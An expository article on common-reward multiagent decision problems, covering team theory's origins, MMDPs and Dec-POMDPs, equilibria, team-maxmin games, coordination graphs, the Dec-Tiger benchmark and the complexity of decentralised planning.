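# Common-Reward Multiagent Decision Problems and the Assumption That Teammates Share One Objective

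## Several decision-makers with one payoff

A common-reward multiagent decision problem is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act on the same world and all receive the same payoff. Researchers use such models to plan for teams of robots, networks of sensors, computers that share a communication channel and, more recently, groups of AI language models working on one task. Team members can act differently and know different things, but they must share one objective. This restriction greatly simplifies planning because there is only one number to maximise, so for many purposes the planner can treat the team as a single agent. Economists adopted the restriction in the 1950s as a first step, knowing that real organisations violate it.

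### One number in each cell

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a robot or a program. An agent chooses among its actions, and a joint action consists of one action for each agent. A payoff (many authors write "reward" or "utility") is a number for how good the outcome is for an agent. A game consists of the agents, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff function for each agent, which assigns a number to every joint action.

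Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, use the example of robots that clear trash from an office. One robot can carry a small can alone, but a large can takes two. Suppose that there are two robots and that each has to set off now, out of contact with the other, either for the one large can or for a small can of its own. Suppose also that the large can is worth 10 and each small can 2. The payoffs are then:

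| | Robot 2: large can | Robot 2: small can |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: large can** | 10 | 2 |
| **Robot 1: small can** | 2 | 4 |

A robot achieves nothing if it arrives at the large can alone, which is why some cells contain a 2. Most two-player games need two numbers in each cell, one for each player. This game needs only one because both robots receive the same payoff, which makes it a common-reward game.

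A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. In a game played once, it is a single action or a set of probabilities over actions. When the other robot's choice is uncertain, an agent can compare policies by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff times its probability. Let p be the probability that Robot 2 heads for the large can. For Robot 1, the expected value of heading for the large can is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, and that of heading for the small can is 2p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 2p. The large can is better when p is above 1/5.

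A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own part alone. It is an equilibrium for both robots to go to the large can, since a robot that switches alone lowers the payoff from 10 to 2. It is also an equilibrium for both to go to small cans, since a robot that switches alone lowers the payoff from 4 to 2. Only the first is team-optimal, meaning that no other joint policy has a higher expected common reward. A shared payoff therefore does not guarantee that the robots reach the best outcome.

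### The same objective on a different scale

Two agents can have the same objective even if their payoff numbers differ. Let u be the payoff in the table, and suppose Robot 2's manufacturer uses 3u + 5 instead. Robot 2's payoffs are then 35, 11 and 17 where Robot 1's are 10, 2 and 4. If p is the chance that Robot 1 goes for the large can, Robot 2 expects 11 + 24p from going there too and 17 − 6p from going for the small one. The large can is the better choice when p is above 1/5, the same threshold as before. The threshold doesn't change because the expected value of 3u + 5 is always three times the expected value of u, plus 5, so both scales rank Robot 2's options in the same order.

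Robots with a common reward can have scores that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Suppose that Robot 2's score were the square of u, giving 100, 4 and 16. The two robots would still agree about any pair of certain outcomes, because the order is unchanged, but the threshold for choosing the large can would fall to 1/9 for Robot 2. If each robot saw a 15 percent chance that the other would be at the large can, the small can would have the higher expected u, while the large can would have the higher expected square of u. The robots would disagree about which can to choose, so they would not have a common reward in the sense that planning under uncertainty requires.

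The added amount must also be the same for every outcome. If Robot 2 gets a bonus of 20 whenever Robot 1 goes to a small can, the Nash equilibria stay the same, because Robot 2's own move does not affect the bonus and so its best replies do not change. But Robot 2 now gets 24 when both go to small cans and 10 when both go to the large one, while Robot 1 still gets 4 and 10. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, works with a class of games that includes this one, in which each player's gain from switching actions is a positive multiple of the change in a single shared function. Such games have the same equilibria as a team that maximises the shared function, but their players may prefer different equilibria.

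### From one choice to a sequence

The standard sequential models build on the Markov decision process, in which one agent repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts and collects a reward, and in which the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action. With several agents and one reward it becomes a multiagent Markov decision process, or MMDP. Oliehoek and Amato write it as the tuple ⟨D, S, A, T, R, h⟩:

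- D is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states. For the trash robots a state would include their positions, their battery levels and how full each can is.
- A is the set of joint actions, with one action for each agent in each.
- T is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and joint action.
- R is the reward function. It gives one number, for the whole team, for each state and joint action.
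- h is the horizon, the number of time steps.

The team aims to maximise the expected sum of R over the h steps. Every agent in an MMDP sees the full state, so a planner can treat the team as a single agent, choosing a joint action for each state and giving each agent its part.

Each trash robot observes only part of the state, namely its own battery level and whatever is within range of its sensors. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, models this case as a tuple ⟨D, S, A, T, R, Ω, O, h, b₀⟩, which adds Ω, O and b₀ to the MMDP. Ω is the set of joint observations, each made up of one observation per agent. O gives the probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the state it led to. b₀ is the probability distribution over starting states. An agent's policy now maps the history of its own observations to an action, and a joint policy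 is one such mapping for each agent. A good policy for one agent therefore has to allow for what the others may have seen, which makes planning far harder than in the MMDP.

The definition covers communication through ordinary actions and observations, with no separate component for messages. For example, two agents can communicate if one has the action "mark blackboard" and the other can observe "mark on blackboard". Oliehoek and Amato also assume that the agents do not observe the shared rewards while they act, since a reward could reveal something about the state that the observations leave out.

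In a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game, each agent i has its own reward function rᵢ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the model to Shapley's 1953 work and its use for learning agents to Littman in 1994. The game is usually defined as a tuple of states, an action set for each agent, transition probabilities, the separate reward functions, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

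Changing only the rewards turns one of Oliehoek and Amato's benchmark team problems into a game of this kind. Two computers share a channel. Each either has a message waiting or does not, which makes four states, and each can send or stay silent. If both send at once, the messages collide and neither gets through. The team earns 1 for every message that gets through, whoever sent it, so when both have a message waiting, the reward is the same whichever goes first. If each computer were instead credited only with its own messages, the states, actions, collisions and observations would stay the same, but when both had a message waiting, each would do better on that step if the other waited.

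| Model | Rewards | What each agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| MMDP | one for all agents | the full state |
| Dec-POMDP | one for all agents | its own observations |
| Stochastic game | one for each agent | the full state |
| Partially observable stochastic game | one for each agent | its own observations |

Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the Dec-POMDP as the subclass of partially observable stochastic games in which all agents have the same reward.

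### Where the model comes from

The economist Jacob Marschak wanted a scientific theory of organisations but thought the task too big to take on at once. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) began with "a particularly simple form of organization which we call a team". The same year, Radner and Marschak (1955) circulated *Team Decision Problems*, the discussion paper that became Radner's 1962 article, which set out the mathematics. Ui explains that people in an organisation control different actions, act on different information and have different goals, and that Marschak and Radner kept the first two differences and dropped the third. Ui calls the common goal "a technical requirement" that keeps the model tractable. I think this describes its status at the time well, because Marschak and Radner were not reporting a discovery about how firms behave.

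Radner later placed team theory between the theory of one person's decisions under uncertainty and game theory, in his entry on teams in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (Radner, 2018 edition).

In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves observed that the standard team problem involves no incentive problem because there is no conflict of interest, and then applied the methods of team theory to incentives. Later economists also used the word "team" more loosely. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) compares Marschak and Radner's 1972 definition, an organisation whose members "have only common interests", with Holmström's 1982 definition, which requires only that the members' productive inputs be related. Members of a team in Holmström's sense can therefore have different aims. Control engineers kept the strict meaning. Ho and Chu (1972) described a team as having a single goal or payoff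 common to all its members.

Computer scientists working on planning also came to assume a single payoff. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) introduced the MMDP as a special kind of game in which the agents share one utility function. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) defined the Dec-POMDP by dropping Boutilier's condition that all agents have the same information, but kept the single reward without specifically defending it.

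Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, stated the assumption more explicitly. They extended economic team theory to include communication and change over time, and assumed that team members work selflessly towards the common goal and have no private goals. In their words, "each team member wants exactly what is best for the team as a whole". They conceded that this is a minimal notion of a team. Other theorists had defined teams partly by joint commitments, or by members' intentions that their teammates succeed. Pynadath and Tambe treated these as ways a team might raise its reward, to be judged by how much they raise it.

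The definition has hardly changed since. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), a study of agents that must cooperate with partners they did not train with, still starts from a Dec-POMDP with one reward function for everyone. Researchers now apply the definition to language models as well. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) models a planner, a writer, a reviewer, a coder and a tester this way, with a joint reward combining task quality, speed, coordination efficiency and compliance with rules. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026), an observation is typically a prompt, an action is a whole generated response, and a single joint reward scores the responses of all the agents.

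### Three claims in one assumption

Pynadath and Tambe's wording lets readers see that "the teammates share one objective" combines three claims, any of which can be false while the other two are true.

**The payoffs agree.** The agents' payoffs are the same up to a positive scaling and an added constant, so a better outcome for one is better for all. The two computers that each get credit only for their own messages don't meet this condition. Each may know the other's rewards and act on its own without error, but they have no common payoff to maximise.

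**The agreement is common knowledge.** Everyone knows that the payoffs agree, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Pynadath and Tambe assume that their entire model is common knowledge. Suppose both trash robots actually have the payoffs in the first table, but Robot 1 puts a 90 percent probability on Robot 2 belonging to a contractor who counts only small cans, in which case Robot 2 would certainly go to a small can. The chance of meeting Robot 2 at the large can is then at most 1/10, below the threshold of 1/5, so Robot 1 goes to a small can. If Robot 2 can foresee this, its best reply is also a small can. The team gets 4 when it could have had 10, even though the robots' payoffs are identical.

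Suppose instead that Robot 1 is certain of Robot 2's payoffs, but Robot 2 wrongly believes that Robot 1 has the doubts just described. Robot 2 then goes to a small can, and if Robot 1 predicts this, it does the same. Common knowledge of the payoffs would remove this reason for settling on 4, but it would not guarantee the 10, because both robots going to small cans would still be an equilibrium.

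The model that Pynadath and Tambe take to be common knowledge includes more than the reward. A Dec-POMDP has one transition function, one observation function and one starting distribution, so the agents also agree on the probabilities. Radner likewise defines the members of a team as having common interests "and beliefs". Two robots with the same R but different estimates of how fast a battery drains could rank joint policies differently.

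**The agents in fact act on the common payoff.** In most of the work described here, a designer or a manager writes the reward function down first, and the agents may then act on something else. Where someone has inferred the payoffs from behaviour, a game theorist could fairly object that this assumption adds nothing, because an agent's payoff is whatever its choices maximise. Groves notes that employees may pursue objectives quite different from the organisation's, particularly when its leaders cannot monitor what they do. One department can quietly work to a different objective even when everyone in the firm knows the official one and knows that everyone else knows it.

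A trained system can have the same gap. Qiu and colleagues' joint reward is a formula that scores the team's work during training. Whether the trained reviewer or tester acts to raise that score on new tasks depends on what it learned. Even an agent with no competing aim can fail to achieve the common payoff because it plans badly.

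## How a team is planned for as one agent

If all three claims hold and every agent sees the full state, a planner can use methods designed for a single agent, because a Markov decision process places no limit on what counts as an action. For example, "Robot 1 moves and Robot 2 waits" can be one action.

### From joint actions to separate instructions

The planner begins by replacing individual actions with joint actions. Two robots with two actions each have four joint actions, which become the four options of one imaginary agent. The planner then writes down the Bellman equation, which defines the best value obtainable from each state:

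V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here a is a joint action, R and T are the reward and transition functions of the MMDP, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The equation is the same as for a single agent, except that the maximum is over joint actions. If the agents had separate rewards, each would have its own equation and could not solve it without knowing what the others would do.

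For example, suppose two robots have to push a heavy crate. They start in a state called Far. If both move, the team's reward is −1 and they reach a state called Near. If both push in Near, the team earns 10 and the task ends. Any other joint action earns 0 and leaves the state unchanged. Let γ be 0.9.

One way to solve the equation is to start with a value of 0 for both states, work out the right-hand side, put the results back in, and repeat until nothing changes:

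| Round | V(Near) | V(Far) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |

In round 1, moving is worth only −1, because Near still has a value of 0. In round 2, moving is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. In round 3, staying in Far for one more step is worth only 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the values have settled.

The best joint action is (move, move) in Far and (push, push) in Near. The planner gives Robot 1 the first entry of each pair and Robot 2 the second. Both robots see the state, so they switch from moving to pushing at the same time without communicating. If they have only private observations, they can fail to switch together, because a robot may not know which state it is in.

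Ties between optimal joint actions also need care. Suppose the robots earn 10 by pushing the crate together from either the left or the right, and the crate stays put if they choose different sides. V(Near) is still 10, but a robot that solves the equation by itself and picks the left achieves nothing if the other has picked the right. Boutilier's reduction of the MMDP to a single agent therefore holds only if the agents agree on which optimal joint action to carry out. A central planner ensures this by sending out both instructions, but robots that plan separately could each choose their part of a different optimal joint action.

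### Why nobody gains by leaving the plan

A team-optimal joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, and the proof is short. Let V(π) be the expected common reward of a joint policy π, and let π* be team-optimal. Suppose agent i drops its part of π* and follows some other policy πᵢ′, while the others carry on with their parts, written π*₋ᵢ. Together they are still following a joint policy, and no joint policy has a higher value than π*. So

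V(πᵢ′, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ V(π*).

Agent i's payoff is V, up to a positive scaling and an added constant, so agent i has not gained. The same holds for every agent and every alternative policy.

The proof also holds when several agents deviate from the plan together. The result is still a joint policy, so its value is at most V(π*), and no coalition can gain by deviating, including the coalition of all agents. Not every Nash equilibrium has this property. For example, when both trash robots go to small cans, they would gain by switching together.

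The argument still holds when each agent's observations are private, as long as the agents who leave do not start to pool theirs. Pooling would let them use policies that the planner did not compare.

An equilibrium is not always optimal, as the small-can equilibrium shows. Solving the Bellman equation avoids suboptimal equilibria, but agents that adapt to each other one at a time may still reach one.

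### What the planner can leave out

A common reward removes any incentive for a team member to depart from the plan that is best for the team. Zhang (2025), in *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players*, uses an example without a common reward, a game of chicken in which each of two team members either dares or yields. If both yield, each gets 6. If one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, both get 0. (The game also has an opponent, but one of the opponent's actions is always better for it, so the team can predict its move.) A planner who treats the two members as one agent and maximises their total will tell both to yield, for a total of 12. But each member can then get 7 by daring while the other yields, and if both dare, both get 0.

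This planner would need a binding commitment, such as a contract that neither member can break. The planner for the crate robots does not need one, since each robot's best reply to the plan is to follow it. This stays true throughout the task because solving the Bellman equation gives the best joint action in every state, including states the robots reach by accident. Neither robot therefore has a reason to revise the plan on arriving in Near.

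Threats also serve no purpose. Robot 1 could threaten to stop pushing unless Robot 2 cooperates, but both would lose the same 10 if it stopped, and Robot 2 already prefers to cooperate. The robots have nothing to bargain over, because they rank all joint policies in the same order. A side payment normally makes an agent prefer an option it would otherwise refuse, but neither robot needs one to accept the best joint policy.

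The planner also does not need randomness. In Zhang's game, by contrast, a mediator can improve on every Nash equilibrium by drawing lots. Half the time it tells both members to yield. Otherwise it tells one member, chosen with equal probability, to dare and the other to yield. Each member hears only its own instruction, so a member told to yield cannot be sure that the other will yield too, and gains nothing by disobeying. The expected total is 10.5, while the best Nash equilibrium gives about 9.3.

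With a common reward and no opponent, a randomised plan never beats the best deterministic plan. Its expected reward is an average of the expected rewards of the deterministic plans it chooses between, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. If each trash robot tosses its own coin to choose a can, the expected payoff is (10 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 4.5. If they share one coin toss and both go to the large can on heads and to small cans on tails, the expected payoff is 7. If both always go to the large can, the payoff is 10.

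In *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, Meshram (2021) proves the same result for one-shot team problems in which members have different observations. Meshram interprets this to mean that a team gains nothing from a coordinator who only mixes the members' actions and knows nothing about the state of the world. A signal that depends on the state can help, but the benefit comes from the information it carries.

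The averaging argument works only if every deterministic joint policy is available. Suppose two computers on a shared channel each have a message waiting, and a designer must load the same program on both, with no way of telling them apart. Any deterministic program makes both send or both stay silent, so no message gets through. If each independently sends with probability 1/2, one message gets through half the time. The designer cannot use the better plan, in which one computer sends and the other waits.

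### When the team has an opponent

Randomizing becomes useful to a team when someone else can respond to its plan. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies games in which team members with identical payoffs face one adversary whose payoff is the negative of theirs.

The lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) describe a version of matching pennies in which two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. The team wins 1 from the opponent if all three pennies match, and otherwise nobody wins anything. The opponent is assumed to know the team's plan but not the outcome of any coin toss in it.

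If the plan is deterministic, the opponent can always avoid a match, and the team gets 0. If the teammates instead randomise independently, choosing heads with probabilities x and y, the team's expected payoff is xy when the opponent chooses heads and (1 − x)(1 − y) when the opponent chooses tails. The product of these payoffs is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller payoff is at most 1/4, which the teammates can achieve by each flipping a fair coin.

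If the teammates can share one secret coin toss, they can both choose heads or both choose tails, each with probability 1/2. They then match the opponent half the time whatever the opponent does, which doubles their guaranteed payoff. They cannot guarantee more, because an opponent who tosses a fair coin limits them to 1/2.

The earlier argument about averages fails because the team now maximises its payoff against the opponent's best response. Each deterministic plan is worth 0 against the opponent's best response to it, but those responses differ, and the opponent must choose one response to the whole mixture.

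When teammates must randomise independently, the plan with the best guaranteed payoff is part of what von Stengel and Koller called a team-maxmin equilibrium. They proved that it is the best Nash equilibrium for the team, according to *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023). All team-maxmin equilibria of a game have the same value, which *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) describes as an antidote to the usual problem of choosing among equilibria.

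Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, worked out how much a team can lose when it can't correlate its actions. In a game with n players, counting the adversary, and m actions each, a correlated team can guarantee up to m^(n−2) times as much as an uncorrelated one. In matching pennies, m is 2 and n is 3, so the factor of 2 is the largest possible. With three teammates and ten actions each, the factor could reach 100.

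Sharing randomness also makes planning easier in one respect, because a team that can correlate its actions is again a single player. A planner can then find the team's best plan by linear programming, although the program has a variable for every joint action. Without correlation, finding the team-maxmin equilibrium is much harder. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals note in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* that even finding some exact Nash equilibrium is complete for the complexity class CLS, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems in that class.

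Teammates can share randomness without talking during play. Farina describes them writing several complete plans in advance, sealing each in an envelope, and opening one at random just before the game. They could also use a common clock to seed the same random number generator, as long as the opponent cannot repeat the calculation.

### The price of joint actions

Planning for a team as one agent means choosing among a very large number of joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions (10⁵), and a sixth such agent raises the number to a million. The simplest method checks every joint action in every state each time it updates the values.

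Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001), reduced this cost by using the fact that each agent often affects only a few others directly. In their example, the value of a joint action by four agents is a sum of local terms:

Q = Q₁(a₁, a₂) + Q₂(a₂, a₄) + Q₃(a₁, a₃) + Q₄(a₃, a₄)

A coordination graph represents this structure, with a node for each agent and an edge between any two agents that share a term. The planner can then maximise over one agent at a time:

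1. Agent 4 appears only in Q₂ and Q₄. For each pair of actions by agents 2 and 3, the planner finds agent 4's best reply and records its value in a table.
2. For each pair of actions by agents 1 and 2, the planner finds agent 3's best reply, using Q₃ and the table from step 1.
3. For each action by agent 1, it finds agent 2's best reply in the same way.
4. It picks agent 1's best action and then reads off the replies of agents 2, 3 and 4.

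This method gives an exact answer. For four agents with ten actions each, it makes 1,000 + 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 2,110 comparisons, while a full search compares 10,000 joint actions. The difference grows quickly with the number of agents. For thirty agents in a ring, the method makes 28,110 comparisons, while a full search would make 10³⁰.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the running time as exponential in the graph's induced width but linear in the number of agents. The induced width is the largest number of other agents whose actions any one table has to cover. It is 2 for a ring and 1 for a tree.

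In a problem with many steps, the planner must also break the value of future states into local pieces. Guestrin and colleagues approximated this value, V, by a weighted sum of functions that each depend on a few parts of the state, and found the weights with a linear program. They tested the method on simulated computer networks in which an agent at each machine decides whether to reboot it. Rebooting repairs the machine but loses whatever it was running, and a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. A network of 30 machines has over 10²⁸ states and about a billion joint actions. For a given type of network, the running time grew linearly with the number of machines. On the two network types they compared, the plans earned more reward than those of two earlier methods based on sharing rewards or values among agents.

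These plans were only approximately optimal, with no general guarantee of how close they came. One network, a ring of rings, had an induced width too large for the more detailed of the two approximations.

Researchers still use such decompositions. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists sensor networks, wind farms and mobile networks as suitable cases, and *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies them to cooperative problems in which each agent's dynamics depend only on its neighbourhood. But *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that for some common-reward problems no sum of terms for pairs of agents equals the true value, and notes that exact maximisation is NP-hard on general graphs with cycles. For example, if three robots receive a reward of 1 when all three lift a beam and 0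 otherwise, no sum of terms for pairs of robots equals the reward in every case.

Another approach lets the agents choose in turn. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a simple joint policy the team already has. Agent 1 chooses its best action assuming the others follow the old policy, agent 2 chooses given agent 1's new action, and so on. Five agents with ten actions each then need 50 evaluations per step instead of 100,000. Bertsekas proves that the new policy is never worse than the old one.

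However, the new policy may be no better than the starting one. If the trash robots start from the small-can equilibrium, neither gains by switching alone, so the team never tries the large can. Bertsekas recognises this problem but expects it to be rare in practice, because starting policies are usually simple rules that some agent can improve on alone. That seems reasonable for many control problems, but less so where several agents must change at once to succeed.

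### When there is no single maximum

All these methods need a single number for each joint action. In a variant of the earlier crate example, the robots can still push from either side, but their rewards now depend on which side they choose. Pushing from the left gives Robot 1 a reward of 8 and Robot 2 a reward of 2. Pushing from the right gives them 3 and 6, respectively. The states, the actions and the movement of the crate are unchanged.

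The planner can no longer compute V(Near), because neither (8, 2) nor (3, 6) is better for both robots. It also can't compute V(Far), which depends on V(Near). If moving reduces each robot's reward by 1, the plans available from Far, where the task starts, are worth (6.2, 0.8) and (1.7, 4.4), and again neither is better for both robots.

The same obstacle arises when a single agent has several objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that lists of values give only a partial ordering of policies, so a planner cannot tell which policy is optimal without knowing how to prioritise the objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes how a function that turns each list into one number gives the problem a single objective again.

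Whether left or right is better depends on the function used to combine the robots' payoffs. Adding the payoffs favours the left, by 10 to 9. If Robot 1's payoff has weight w and Robot 2's has weight 1 − w, the left is better only when w is above 4/9. A planner that maximises the lower payoff would choose the right, where that payoff is 3 instead of 2. Measuring the crate or the robots cannot settle which rule to use.

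The robots now also have a reason to negotiate. If the payoffs are in money, Robot 1 could offer Robot 2 any amount between 4 and 5 to push from the left, and both would get more than they would by pushing from the right, though they would still disagree about the amount.

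## When teammates see different things

If each crate robot had only its own private observations, the two would still share one objective, and every joint policy would still have a single value. But neither robot could tell from its own observations what the other was about to do.

### Two agents and a tiger

Researchers often study this difficulty in Dec-Tiger, a benchmark that Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003. Two agents face two doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other a treasure, and both arrangements are equally likely. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. Oliehoek and Amato give the team's rewards:

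| Joint action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

When both agents listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. When either opens a door, the tiger and the treasure swap or stay put at random, and the sounds heard on that step give no information about where the tiger is. Neither agent learns what the other heard or did.

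Suppose the game lasts two steps. The agents could listen once and then each open the door opposite the sound. Both would find the treasure with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, both would find the tiger with probability 0.0225, and they would open different doors with probability 0.255. The expected reward for the second step is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2. They do better to listen again, which gives −2 for that step and −4 in total.

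Yet when both agents hear the tiger on the same side, it is there 97 percent of the time. Agents who could tell each other what they heard would open the other door whenever their sounds agreed and earn about 10.8 over the two steps.

With three steps, the optimal plan is to listen twice, then open a door only after hearing the tiger twice on the other side. An agent whose two sounds disagree listens again. Each agent hears two correct sounds with probability 0.7225, two wrong ones with probability 0.0225 and one of each with probability 0.255. Combining these for two agents gives an expected reward for the last step of

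0.5220 × 20 + 0.3685 × 9 − 0.0650 × 2 − 0.0005 × 50 − 0.0325 × 100 − 0.0115 × 101 ≈ 9.19.

The two rounds of listening cost 4, which leaves 5.19. The same calculation for other assumptions about who knows what shows how much the team loses by keeping its observations private:

| What the agents know | Best expected total over three steps |
|---|---|
| Both see where the tiger is | 60 |
| They share every sound at once | 13.02 |
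| They share every sound one step late | 8.82 |
| They never share | 5.19 |

The reward function is the same in every row.

*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) lists the optimal values for two to six steps as −4, 5.19, 4.80, 7.03 and 10.38. The value falls between three and four steps because the agents cannot wait without a penalty. With four steps, they can reach 4.80 by listening three times and opening a door only after three matching sounds. The third round of listening reduces the total reward by 2 but raises the expected reward of the last step by only 1.61.

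Koops (2024), in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, extended the exact values to twelve steps, where the optimum is 20.76. The optimal values for six, nine and twelve steps are two, three and four times the three-step value, so repeating the three-step plan is optimal at those lengths. For a hundred steps, the best policy Koops found earns 170.91, and the optimum is at most 206.44.

### Why the planner cannot settle one choice at a time

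A three-step policy for one agent has to specify an action before any sound, after each of two possible sounds, and after each of four possible pairs of sounds. That makes seven choices among three actions, or 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. The two agents together have 2,187², or about 4.8 million. For four steps the number of joint policies is about 2 × 10¹⁴, and for six steps it is about 10⁶⁰. In general, with n agents who each have A actions and O possible observations, the number over h steps is

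A^(n(O^h − 1)/(O − 1)).

The horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent, so the count grows doubly exponentially.

A single agent with a noisy sensor also has a huge number of policies, but it does not need to search them all. It can condense everything it has observed into a belief, which is a probability for each state, and choose the best action for each belief separately. Koops points out that making these choices independently takes exponentially less computation than checking every policy.

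Dec-Tiger does not allow this. Suppose Agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left twice, and so believes there is a 97 percent chance that it is there. If Agent 2 is following the optimal plan, Agent 1 should open the right door. But if Agent 2 were certain to open the left door regardless, Agent 1 should open the left door too, even with the same belief about the tiger, because the penalty is 50 for meeting the tiger together and 100 for opening different doors.

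An agent therefore needs probabilities for what its partner will do as well as for the state. But the partner's behaviour is part of the joint policy the planner is still looking for. Oliehoek and Amato explain that a planner can use these wider beliefs to work out what would be best if the others behaved in a given way, but that the beliefs do not give an agent the fixed summary of its history that an ordinary belief does.

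Some histories are interchangeable. In Dec-Tiger, for example, an agent learns the same thing from hearing left and then right as from hearing right and then left. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* presents a method that merges such histories without losing optimality. With a horizon of four steps, the older search method took 563 seconds on Dec-Tiger, while the version with merging took about a quarter of a second.

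### How hard the general problem is

Bernstein and colleagues studied the problem of finding an optimal joint policy, posed as the yes-or-no question of whether some joint policy earns at least a given amount. They proved that this question is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer could check a correctly guessed solution in exponential time. Here the guess is a joint policy, which can take exponential time just to write down. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and at least as hard as anything else in it.

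No algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, because NEXP is provably larger than P, the class of problems that can be solved that quickly. Most theorists believe that NEXP is also larger than EXP, the class solvable in exponential time. If so, the worst cases take more than exponential time. By contrast, Markov decision processes are in P, and the single-agent problem with noisy observations is complete for PSPACE, which lies within EXP.

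The proof uses a puzzle about covering a square board with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles match. The board can be enormous, because its width takes only a few digits to write down. Bernstein and colleagues built a team problem in which each of two agents sees one random location on the board and names a tile for it without knowing the other's location. The team loses reward if the agents name different tiles for the same location or clashing tiles for neighbouring ones. To avoid this for every pair of locations, both agents must answer from the same correct tiling, so finding a good joint policy is as hard as solving the puzzle.

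The two agents in this construction have no conflict of interest. The problem is equally hard when their combined observations would reveal the full state, so the difficulty comes from dividing the information between agents who cannot pool it.

Approximate solutions are no easier to find in the worst case. Oliehoek and Amato cite a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that coming within a fixed distance of the optimum is also NEXP-complete. But if each agent fully observes its own part of the state, and no agent's actions affect another's part or observations, the problem drops to NP-complete. Koops found an exact solution to one small problem of this kind, a version of the recycling robots, over 1,500 steps.

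### A coordinator who knows what everyone knows

Many teams share some of their information, such as a public signal or reports that arrive late. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to use the agents' common information to reduce the team's problem to one with a single decision-maker.

They divide each agent's information into a common part, which every agent has, and a private part. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common part. Because the best action may depend on private information, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription rather than a single action. A prescription is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might privately know. In Dec-Tiger, one prescription is "open the right door if you heard the tiger on the left, and otherwise listen".

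Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with a one-shot problem. Two agents both see one yes-or-no signal, each also sees a private yes-or-no signal, and each chooses between two actions. An agent's policy must cover four combinations of signals, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, and there are 256 pairs to evaluate. Once the coordinator has seen the shared signal, it only needs to give each agent a prescription for how to act on the private one. Each agent has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs to evaluate for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in all.

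In a problem with many steps, the coordinator carries a belief π, which gives a probability to each combination of the state and the agents' private information. At every step:

1. The coordinator chooses a pair of prescriptions, γ₁ and γ₂, on the basis of π.
2. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information and acts.
3. The agents share some new information, z, under a rule fixed in advance.
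4. The coordinator updates its belief by Bayes' rule to F(π, γ₁, γ₂, z).

The best value from step t onwards is then

V_t(π) = max over (γ₁, γ₂) of E[ R + V_{t+1}(F(π, γ₁, γ₂, z)) ].

This is the Bellman equation again, with beliefs in place of states and pairs of prescriptions in place of joint actions. Solving it backwards from the last step gives a team-optimal joint policy.

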